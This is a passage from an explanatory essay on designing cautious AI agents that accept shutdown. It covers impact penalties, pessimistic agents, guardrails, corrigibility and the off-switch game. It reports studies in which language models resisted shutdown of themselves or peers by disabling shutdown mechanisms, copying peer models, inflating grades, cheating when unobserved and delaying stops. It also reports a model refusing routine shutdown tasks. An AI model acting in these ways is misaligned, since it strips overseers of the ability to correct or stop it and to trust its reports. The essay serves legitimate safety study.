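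Raising λ for extra caution eventually stops the agent from finishing its task. Finishing ends the run, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals the scale, which makes the reward for finishing 1 − λ. That reward is 0.33 when λ is 0.67, but it is negative when λ is above 1, so the agent never finishes.

### Setting the strength of the penalty

Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that AUP also scales to more complex environments. But designers still had to choose λ by trial and error, and the auxiliary values are hard to calculate for an agent that sends email or writes code. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, address both problems. In their method, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

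U(s, a) − λₜ Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where U is the agent's own score for the action and a₀ is a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone. Each qᵢ is a score from an overseer, which can be a smaller language model or a simple rule. After each action, the strength of the penalty changes:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the harm the action did, α is the rate of harm the operators will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α and η both at 0.1, a violation with ℓₜ = 1 raises λ by 0.09 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless actions therefore cancel the increase from one violation, which keeps the long-run rate of violations at about one in ten.

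They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers for matters such as harm and honesty. These are the results for one game, averaged over ten runs:

| | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least harmful action | 0% | 35.0 |
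| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the 15% target, violations fell by about two fifths with no loss of reward, but the stricter targets reduced the reward. The method also stayed close to its targets in a second test, in which weak overseers reviewed the work of a stronger coding agent that was sometimes told to misbehave.

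This clearly improves on guessing λ, and most of the violations in the games are harms to other people. The formula contains no term for the agent's survival, and a large enough λ makes the agent fall back on the baseline. But the adjustment learns from harm that has already happened, so it would come too late for an agent that could cause one disaster in its lifetime. Overman and Bayati therefore say it is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

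The method also assumes that the baseline does no harm. If the baseline is to stand still while somebody drowns, the overseer gives a rescue a very different harm score, and the method penalizes the rescue because it uses the absolute value of the difference. In the games, Overman and Bayati avoided this by using the least harmful available action as the baseline, which requires a person or model to identify that action.

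Other recent work looks at whether people can undo what an agent has done. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into classes by reversibility. *POLAR* (2026) scores a language model's use of software tools from 0 to 1. Actions that another action exactly reverses score high, those that people can only compensate for score lower, and irreversible ones score 0. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) counts a payment or a sent email as a side effect if, compared with a null action, it changes something outside the agent and the agent can't freely and instantly reverse it. A contract can specify the null action, which at least makes somebody choose the baseline openly.

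Reversibility is easier to check than harm, but a reversible action can still do lasting harm. An agent that turns off a ventilator for ten minutes can turn it back on, but that won't undo the harm to the patient.

### Pessimism and asking for help

Agents often do damage because they guess what people want when they could ask. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the model did something it had no authority to do, such as changing the wrong record or writing to the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous instructions and averaged 8.4% on the others. Even among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. A rule for when to ask would be especially useful for ambiguous tasks.

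*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposed such a rule for an idealized agent. The agent considers many possible world models and gives each a probability based on what it has seen. It selects models from the most probable down until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the plan whose worst case across those models is best.

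Suppose three world models have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A familiar action earns 0.5 in all of them. A new one earns 0.9 in the first, 0.8 in the second and 0 in the third. With β at 0.85, the agent considers only the first two models. The new action's worst case is 0.8, so the agent tries it. With β at 0.95, the agent considers all three models. The new action's worst case is now 0, so the agent sticks with the familiar one. New things tend to trigger the agent's caution, as they do a mouse's, because the world models tend to disagree about them.

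This agent can instead hand the decision to a *mentor*, who may be a person. At each step it draws one plausible world model and one plausible guess about how the mentor behaves, and estimates the reward the mentor would get. It defers if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case reward is zero whatever it does. The second condition is an advantage over an impact penalty, which treats doing nothing as safe by definition, because this agent asks for help when acting and doing nothing might both be disastrous. That works only if the mentor can answer in time.

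Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero. Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. The designers don't have to describe the event in advance.

The proof relies on a strange kind of world model. For any event that has never happened, there is a model that matches reality exactly until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen can refute this model. If β is high enough to include it, causing the event has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent respects the precedent is at least

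1 − (1 − β) / w

where w is the probability the agent gave that world model at the start. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999. (Letting the mentor act for a while first can make w larger.)

The loss in this design is low reward, so the designers determine whose harm counts by choosing what to reward. The design doesn't refer to the agent's survival, but an agent that can earn reward only while running still has a reason to avoid shutdown. However, if nobody had ever disabled an off switch, doing so would be unprecedented, and by the theorem the agent would have a strong reason to leave the switch alone. This protection would end the first time the mentor disabled the switch for maintenance, because that would set a precedent.

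The theorem covers beneficial unprecedented events as well as harmful ones, so a very pessimistic agent would not give the first dose of a new vaccine unless its mentor decided to. The full agent also needs far more computing power than any computer has. The proposal is best read as showing what caution about the unknown could achieve in principle.

### Treating the designer's reward as evidence

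A designer may forget to mention a harm without approving of it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, build this assumption into the agent. Their example is Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, and her training maps contain none. A robot that simply maximizes her reward as written will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

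In *inverse reward design*, the robot treats the stated reward as evidence about what Alice wants. It infers which true rewards would have led her to write that one, given the maps she had in mind. If those maps had no lava, a reward that penalizes lava heavily and one that ignores it lead to the same behavior on them. The robot therefore can't tell from the stated reward which of the two Alice wants, and it has to treat both as possible.

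Suppose the direct route is worth 1 plus whatever the lava is worth, and a detour on dirt is worth 0.8. If the lava could be worth 1, 0 or −10, the direct route could be worth 2, 1 or −9. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

In simple simulations, robots using this method reliably avoided the lava. They did worse when a program first sorted everything they saw into grass, dirt or target, because finding a reward that fitted the behavior on the sorted terrain, and working out how uncertain that reward was, is harder than working from the raw observations. Robots that took the reward literally also did worse with this program, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

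Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold, because that is new too. They suggest that it ask the designer. An unexpected chance to help somebody could look just as risky to such a robot.

Worst-case planning also needs its own baseline. Suppose there are two possible true rewards. Under one, action A is worth 1 more than action B, and under the other it is worth 1 less. If B counts as zero, A could be worth −1, so the robot picks B. If A counts as zero, B could be worth −1, so the robot picks A. The researchers had to choose a baseline to avoid this arbitrariness. With the starting position as the baseline, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure. The average of what the robot would have encountered in training worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. The follow-up paper *Risk-averse Batch Active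 Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparison with a baseline among the ways to plan cautiously.

The loss here is whatever the designer would mind, including harm to others, and the method has no term for survival. A designer wants to replace survival with this kind of loss in the mouse's calculation. Lava would destroy the robot, but the robot avoids it only because Alice might object. If she would rather lose the robot than let it hit a child, and the robot can work this out, it should drive into the lava. However, the experiments tested only the lava, not a risk to anyone else.

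### Blocking actions that are too likely to do harm

All these methods build caution into the agent's own choices. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed a *guardrail*, a separate system that checks each action before the agent can carry it out. It would use a "Scientist AI", which estimates how likely statements are to be true and doesn't pursue goals of its own.

The guardrail takes a safety rule written in ordinary language and estimates the probability that a proposed action would violate at least one plausible interpretation of it. If this probability exceeds a limit, the guardrail rejects the action, and a simpler, more restricted system might take over. This is closer to Nozick's side constraints than a penalty is, because no amount of reward can reverse the rejection. But the guardrail still allows any action whose probability of violation is below the limit.

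The mathematics comes from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is true. A majority vote could overlook a danger that only the correct member can see. Listening to the most alarmed member would be safe, but would give every crank a veto. Their solution is to use the theory with the highest value of

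P(theory given the data) × P(harm given the theory)

and take the probability of harm from that theory. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and they put the chance of harm at 1%, 20% and 90%. The weighted average is about 10%. The products are 0.007, 0.05 and 0.045, so the cautious choice is the second theory, with a 20% chance of harm. If the limit is 15%, a guardrail that averages would allow the action and the cautious one would block it.

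With enough data, the true probability of harm is provably no higher than the cautious estimate if the true theory is among the candidates and each observation is an independent sample from the same source. An agent's observations don't meet the second condition, because they depend on its earlier actions. A second version of the result drops the requirement of independence, but the estimate must then come from whichever plausible theory gives the highest probability of harm.

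They tried both versions on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. It exploded if a payout was too high, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. The strictest guardrails rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but earned very little. The looser ones earned more but often let the machine explode.

Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its limit was 10%, because small risks add up. Over 25 pulls with a 10% risk each, the chance of at least one explosion is about 93%. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day at a risk of 0.1% each has a 63% chance of doing harm on any given day. An agent that takes many actions therefore needs a limit on its total risk as well as on the risk of each action.

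The 2024 paper leaves the meaning of harm open, so designers can count harm to anyone. The guardrail has no goal of keeping the agent running, but the agent may still have a reason to stay on and will look for ways to do so that pass the guardrail's check. One way is to interfere with how people record harm. A theory that predicts harm and one that predicts *recorded* harm fit the data equally well until somebody tampers with the records. Bengio and colleagues suggest continuing to consider both theories and counting the tampering as harm. In the 2025 proposal, they accept that a guardrail may not fully protect against an agent that hides its goals.

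The guardrail can also fail when doing nothing leads to harm. The simplest version in the 2024 paper calculates the probability that the next state of the world is harmful, no matter who caused the harm. Suppose a toddler is about to fall down the stairs, and a robot that tries to catch her has a 70% chance of succeeding. The chance of harm is 30% if it tries and 100% if it doesn't. With a limit of 5%, the guardrail blocks both. Trying is much better, but the guardrail would have to compare it with doing nothing to take that into account.

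The same rule could block the ambulance agent from shutting itself down when its operators ask. Shutting down leads to 3 injuries a day, so a guardrail that counts every injury will reject it if the limit is between 1 and 3. This can happen even if the agent has no wish to survive. To avoid it, the designers have to count only the harm that the agent's actions add to a baseline, and the baseline has to include the possibility that people switch the agent off.

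## How a protective agent could accept shutdown

An agent with no survival drive, like the ambulance dispatcher with a harm-prevention goal, can still resist shutdown if it expects others to suffer when it stops. A constraint against causing harm is safer, but it can also backfire if the agent regards switching something off as causing harm. Language models have behaved in roughly this way when another model faced shutdown.

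### Models that protect other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues gave language models routine jobs at a fictional AI company. The model had to grade another model's work or manage the files on a server, and doing the job honestly would lead to the shutdown or deletion of the other model, its *peer*. Nobody told the model to prevent this. The model read company documents or stored notes that described how well the peer had cooperated with it and rated the peer 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10 for trust.

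Kahn reports that all seven models in the first version of the study protected their peers at significant rates. The seven were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. A later version added Claude Opus 4.5, which did the same. Models raised the peer's grades, interfered with the shutdown mechanism or saved a copy of the peer. In some cases they cheated on the grading only when they thought nobody was watching.

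The models gave the most protection to peers with a good record. In the study's most extreme results, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for such a peer in 99.7% of runs, and Gemini 3 Pro saved a copy of its peer in up to 97%. But all seven models also gave some protection to peers that had been uncooperative, so returning favors can't be the whole explanation.

Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused tasks that would shut a peer down, calling them unethical and arguing that the peer should have a chance to appeal. Operators can deal with a refusal much more easily than with a false grade, because they know the job hasn't been done and can give it to somebody else. Still, Haiku sometimes tried to talk the user out of the shutdown, and a more persuasive model might succeed.

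Having a peer can also make a model protect itself. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang tested four models with and without information about a peer. With that information, GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. A developer who tested either model only without it would have concluded that the model had almost no tendency to protect itself. In Potter and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its own shutdown would leave the peer without a partner.

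Dawn Song, who led Potter and colleagues' research, told Kahn that her team does not know why the models do this. Possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training text and a real motive to preserve others. Safety training may also have taught the models an overly broad idea of harm, so that they extend the rule against hurting people to other models. If so, other-directed caution itself is causing the resistance. Haiku's stated reasons fit this last explanation, though they may not be its real reasons.

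According to Fortune (2026), the researchers warned that such agents could be reluctant to recommend shutdowns or report failures. This matters to companies that use one AI system to check another. The behavior also appeared outside the researchers' own test software. Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently saved copies of peer models when it ran in software that companies use to build agents.

### Human colleagues facing dismissal

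By September 2026, another team had repeated the main experiments with five of the models, using 50 runs for each combination of model, task and relationship. Most effects went in the same direction as before. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some of Gemini 3 Flash's differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their own setup unchanged, so the 99.7% rate is not stable for that model.

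The team then replaced the peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, the rates at which the models protected humans and AI peers did not differ significantly. This makes it less likely that AI systems have a special loyalty to each other. The models may be reluctant to give an honest bad grade when somebody will suffer for it, as a manager might be with a friend. But 50 runs per group are too few to show that the rates are equal, because a true difference of 10 or 15 points could easily go unnoticed.

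The researchers tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Larger models were generally less protective, though the decline was not steady. The smallest model often failed to look up its history with the peer until the researchers added a reminder, so some of the differences between sizes may reflect basic competence.

More reasoning increased protection of peers in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2, while Kimi K3 showed no clear pattern. When Kimi K2.5 did protect a peer, it almost always acknowledged the conflict with its instructions in its written reasoning and gave a justification, so it hadn't misunderstood the task.

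The team also compared three stages in the training of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B. The total of its four misbehavior rates barely changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points. But the model saved fewer copies of its peer as training went on, and more often behaved well only when it thought people were watching. A developer who counted only the saved copies would have thought the training was working.

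These experiments measured how often models protect others, but not why they do it. A language model judged many of the results, and people checked only a sample. The experiments still show that an agent can interfere with a shutdown when it has nothing of its own to lose.

### What a corrigible agent has to do

Designers need to be able to correct the agent even if they try to teach it better values, because they will also make mistakes about whom it should and shouldn't protect. Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a narrower target than specifying everything that people value.

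Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, give four conditions. A corrigible agent must:

1. tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
2. not manipulate or deceive them;
3. tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least report the fault;
4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

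A model that inflates a peer's grade breaks the second condition. But a model that openly disables its peer's off switch might not break any of the conditions, because they cover only the agent itself and the systems it creates. Designers who use several agents would have to extend them to agents that other people have built.

Soares and colleagues then looked for rewards that would make an agent behave like this. The simplest idea is to give the agent its ordinary reward until somebody presses the button, and a separate reward for shutting down after that. Suppose carrying on is worth 10. If shutting down is worth only 4, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 15, it gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by frightening them. Setting the reward at exactly 10 works only until circumstances change. If a train crash makes the ambulance agent's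 work that day worth 50, it again has a reason to prevent the shutdown.

A more careful version continually adjusts the reward so that the agent always expects as much reward from shutting down as from carrying on. Soares and colleagues call this *utility indifference*. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, and it won't give up any ordinary reward just to make a press less likely. But the adjustment creates two new problems.

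The first concerns condition 4. If the ambulance agent writes programs to control traffic lights, it could give each program an off switch. But the adjustment compensates the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown, so it has no reason to make even the smallest effort to add one. Its programs could then go on controlling the lights after the agent has shut down.

The other problem is that the agent plans as though nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 if it comes up heads and nothing if it comes up tails, so that watching it is worth 5 on average. The agent could build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin comes up tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin came up heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. It therefore prefers to arrange its own shutdown whenever there is bad news. An agent that can't reach the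 button might instead do damage to make people press it.

Soares and colleagues also reject penalties for deception and for blocking the shutdown button. The agent would still gain by influencing its programmers, so it would look for methods that the penalties don't cover. They would rather build an agent that has no reason to look for such methods.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, try to give the agent a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. Their robot's goal is to do what a particular person wants, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

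Suppose a home-care robot is considering locking the front door at night, so that a confused old man can't wander into the road. The robot works for his daughter. It thinks there is a 70% chance that she would welcome the lock, which would make the plan worth 10 to her. There is a 30% chance that she would see it as imprisoning her father, which would make it worth −20. Locking the door without asking is worth

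0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

on average. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the daughter always decides correctly, she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot does best by waiting, because her decision contains information that it needs.

In general, if the person always decides in her own interest, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad. Because the robot cares about her interests, it has a reason to accept shutdown. It also has no reason to switch itself off while it waits for her answer.

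People do make mistakes, however. Suppose the daughter makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 7 − 13e, which is more than 1 only if e is below 46%. The robot tolerates fewer mistakes as it becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting without asking | Value of waiting if she makes no mistakes | Error rate above which it stops waiting |
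|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain its plan is good stops deferring to the person overseeing it if there is any chance that she will wrongly stop it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that learns the person's preferences from her signals. If she is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

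Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a formula for the case where the robot's estimate follows a normal distribution. The robot defers when

σ² × S > |μ| × P(correction)

where μ is its average estimate of the plan's value, σ² is the variance of that estimate and P(correction) is the probability that the person overrules its best guess. S measures how strongly her permission depends on the plan's real value. If she decided at random, S would be zero, and the robot would gain nothing by listening to her.

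An agent is sometimes right to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's objective is clearly to drive there safely, and the toddler can't tell when it would be safe to stop, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

But the same reasoning is dangerous in a protective agent, because operators need the off switch most when the agent is confident and wrong. Such an agent tends to be surest about the plainest harms, such as death and injury, and it would cite those as reasons to stay on. With the stakes in the table, an ambulance agent that is 99% sure it saves lives will ignore an operator it expects to be wrong more than about 2% of the time.

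Designers could make the agent less confident, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. Their game also assumes that the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from what she does with the off switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, use them to find out what she wants and then decide for itself. The game also has no penalty for waiting, but an old man who is already walking into the road could be hurt before his daughter answers.

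The robot must also be uncertain about the right things. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that aims to maximize people's inner satisfaction and is unsure only whether opiates or stimulants provide more of it. It would experiment to find out, but it would resist people who tried to stop it from drugging them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that programming errors in the reward can remove such a system's reason to obey a shutdown command. If the care robot's programmers forgot to include the possibility that a locked door is bad, the daughter's attempt to switch it off would only convince the robot that she was mistaken.

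### Why preferences lead to interference

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem in 2024 that helps explain why so many proposals fail. He considers an agent that can prevent people from pressing its shutdown button, cause them to press it, or leave the button alone. The agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

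Thorstad lists the assumptions behind this result. Most of them require the agent to be consistent. Its preferences can't form a cycle or depend on which other options are available, it must prefer a higher chance of a better outcome, and it must plan by predicting its own later choices. The most disputable assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only what happens afterwards.

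An agent that cares only about patients can prefer the future in which it keeps running just as strongly as an agent that fears death. The theorem applies equally to both, because survival is not part of its statement.

Thorstad replies that a request to shut down can change an agent's preferences, just as a command changes his dog's. An agent that respects people's wishes would object to tampering with the button after somebody had asked it to stop, so the disputable assumption would be false. Thornley thinks an aversion to tampering would be hard to train by hand. Thorstad answers that this training is necessary only if the agent would otherwise ignore requests to stop, even to the point of catastrophe, which Thornley has not shown.

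This is a good reply for an agent that has already received a shutdown request. It doesn't help as much before then, when the agent may be able to prevent the request, for instance by hiding a mistake. Thorstad's own definition of the shutdown problem requires that agents not try to prevent requests, but a preference that appears only after a request can't ensure this.

Respect for people's wishes is also ambiguous when people disagree. The operator wants the ambulance agent to stop, and a caller with chest pains wants it to send an ambulance. An agent that respects both still has to choose, and one that cares strongly about patients may side with the caller. The designer would have to teach it that the operator's decision about shutdown takes priority.

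### No preference between long and short lives

Thornley's own proposal is to build agents that have no preference between being on and being off, since by his theorem such a preference leads to interference. These agents have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). Such an agent can prefer helping ten people in five hours to helping eight in five hours, but has no preference between either of these and helping four people in two hours.

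Suppose a care robot will be shut down after two hours or after five. Left alone, it will help 4 people in the short run or 10 in the long one. Blocking the shutdown would take up some of its time, so it would help only 3 or 9, but it would also raise the chance of the long run from 10% to 90%. An ordinary agent compares the averages:

- leaving the switch alone: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6
- blocking shutdown: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4

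It therefore blocks the shutdown. A POST agent compares the two options separately for each length. Blocking means helping 3 people instead of 4 in a two-hour run, and 9 instead of 10 in a five-hour run. Blocking is worse in both cases, so the agent leaves the switch alone. This holds even though the robot wants to help people rather than itself.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave like this. In one set of experiments, an agent collects coins on a grid and can make the run longer by stepping on a particular square. Its reward is the number of coins it collects divided by the largest number possible in a run of that length. The reward also shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same length, so it learns to vary the length instead of always choosing the long run.

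Cullen and colleagues score this variety with a measure they call *neutrality*,

−Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

With two possible run lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, the maximum, while one that chooses the long run 90% of the time scores 0.47. A second measure, *usefulness*, is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of the run. On the test grids, the trained agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than conventionally trained ones, depending on the learning method.

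Cullen and colleagues also trained language models, then tested them in a new kind of situation where they could pay to influence when shutdown happened:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% |
| Llama: average probability of influencing shutdown | 42% | 23% |
| Qwen: prompts where this was the most likely choice | 59% | 1% |
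| Llama: prompts where this was the most likely choice | 53% | 0% |

This is encouraging because the training carried over to a situation the models had not practised. But a model with a 30% chance of paying to influence its shutdown is still unreliable. In a version of the experiment with four language models, the share of answers that influenced shutdown was only 5 to 20 percentage points lower than for models trained on a conventional reward.

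Thorstad's main objection is that POST agents give up too much. He compares their reasoning to the bad argument that you shouldn't pay taxes because you will be richer if you don't, whether or not you go to jail. That argument leaves out the fact that not paying makes jail more likely. A POST agent similarly ignores the effect of its actions on how long it will run.

In Thorstad's example, a run on the grid lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three more, giving the agent time to collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but a neutral one presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer run offers. The high usefulness scores don't reflect the coins it misses, because they compare runs only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

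The objection is strongest when something other than the operators' decision determines how long the agent runs. A care robot should recharge its battery rather than stop in the middle of a shift, and it shouldn't be indifferent to falling down the stairs. Designers might avoid much of the loss by making the agent neutral only about when people press the off switch. It would then still prefer to recharge. But if the operators shut it down by mistake, it would do nothing to change their minds, and the people in its care would suffer the consequences.

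Neutrality about its own running time also wouldn't stop an agent from protecting a peer. Suppose a model will run for an hour whether or not it saves another model from deletion. Both outcomes have the same length, so the model is free to prefer the one in which its peer survives. It could also prefer to spend its last hour building a successor without an off switch. A designer who used Thornley's proposal would still need Soares and colleagues' fourth condition and a rule about other people's agents.

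### Machines that stop in a safe state

Engineers have long built cautious machines that accept being stopped. When something goes wrong, such a machine enters a *safe state*, a condition its designers chose in advance because the machine is unlikely to do harm in it. People then decide what to do next.

The simplest example is the red emergency stop button on factory machinery, which doesn't depend on the machine's main control program. On some machines it cuts the power immediately. On others it cuts the power only after the machine has braked, which is better for a heavy saw that would otherwise keep spinning. After the button is released, somebody has to give a separate command to restart the machine.

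A language-model agent that receives a shutdown request as a message can resist more easily. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, most of the models that failed to stop on the benchmark tasks issued the next command without refusing or asking for a delay. An operator who looked only for refusals would have missed most of these failures. A separate program that could end the process wouldn't depend on the model's answer.

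Letting anyone stop an agent also carries risks. Biyani and colleagues hid fake requests in files, and these stopped Grok 4.6 in 15 of 32 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12. They never stopped Qwen 3.8 27B, the most resistant model on the same tasks. A factory can put its stop button where only people nearby can reach it. A software agent needs a similar restriction, such as requiring a signature that it can check.

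Even a machine that takes great care of itself can leave people in control, as spacecraft do. When a spacecraft detects a serious fault, it typically enters *safe mode*. It turns off nonessential equipment, keeps its power supply and temperature within limits, points an antenna at Earth and waits for engineers there to decide what to do. Self-protection conflicts with human control only if the protective response includes preventing people from intervening.

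Self-driving cars have a comparable response to protect the people in and around them. If a car has a fault, or meets conditions its designers didn't approve it for, it moves to a *minimal risk condition*, which usually means stopping out of the way of traffic. Some cars first ask a human driver to take over. Others stop by themselves and wait for a remote operator or a technician.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

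Whether a state is safe depends on the circumstances. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over normally reduces risk, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

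In other cases, stopping immediately is a mistake. A passenger who sees smoke may pull the emergency brake, but a burning train is much harder to escape from in a tunnel. Many trains therefore let the driver override the brake until the train is out of the tunnel. A nuclear reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds, but its fuel still gives off several percent of the heat it produced at full power and needs cooling. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down as designed after the earthquake, but three of them melted down after the tsunami disabled their cooling.

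The right response can also change during a mission. The New Horizons probe went into safe mode ten days before it reached Pluto in July 2015, and engineers had time to restore it. During the flyby, a signal took about nine hours to reach Earth and return, so waiting for help would have meant missing the planet. The engineers had therefore programmed the probe in advance to recover from faults by itself and resume its observations, but only for a few days around the flyby.

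Soares and colleagues raise the same difficulty for AI. If an agent is in charge of a building site, halting all the heavy machinery at once might endanger the workers. But taking the unfinished building apart first could keep parts of the agent running for days. So the designers have to specify the "shut down" instruction carefully.

An agent that is allowed to finish something before it stops also has an excuse to continue. In one of Biyani and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine but still delayed shutting down because it had completed a software fix and not yet submitted it. Leaving the fix unsubmitted would have hurt nobody. A surgical robot that needs two minutes to close a wound has a much better reason to delay, but an agent that judged such reasons for itself could always find one more thing to finish.

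Designers can limit this by deciding beforehand which tasks the agent may complete and how long each may take. The surgical robot might have two minutes to make the patient safe, with a surgeon ready to take over. A separate device would then disconnect the robot. The time limit has to fit the task, because disconnecting the robot too early could injure the patient.

A good handover also gives a protective agent less reason to resist. If human dispatchers who do the job as well as the ambulance agent can take over within ten minutes, shutting the agent down leads to only about 0.014 more injuries in total, instead of two for every day it stays off. Injuring a technician to prevent the shutdown would do about 70 times as much harm as it avoided, even by the agent's own calculation. But the agent has to believe that the dispatchers are as good as it is, and it may not believe this if it overestimates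 its own work.
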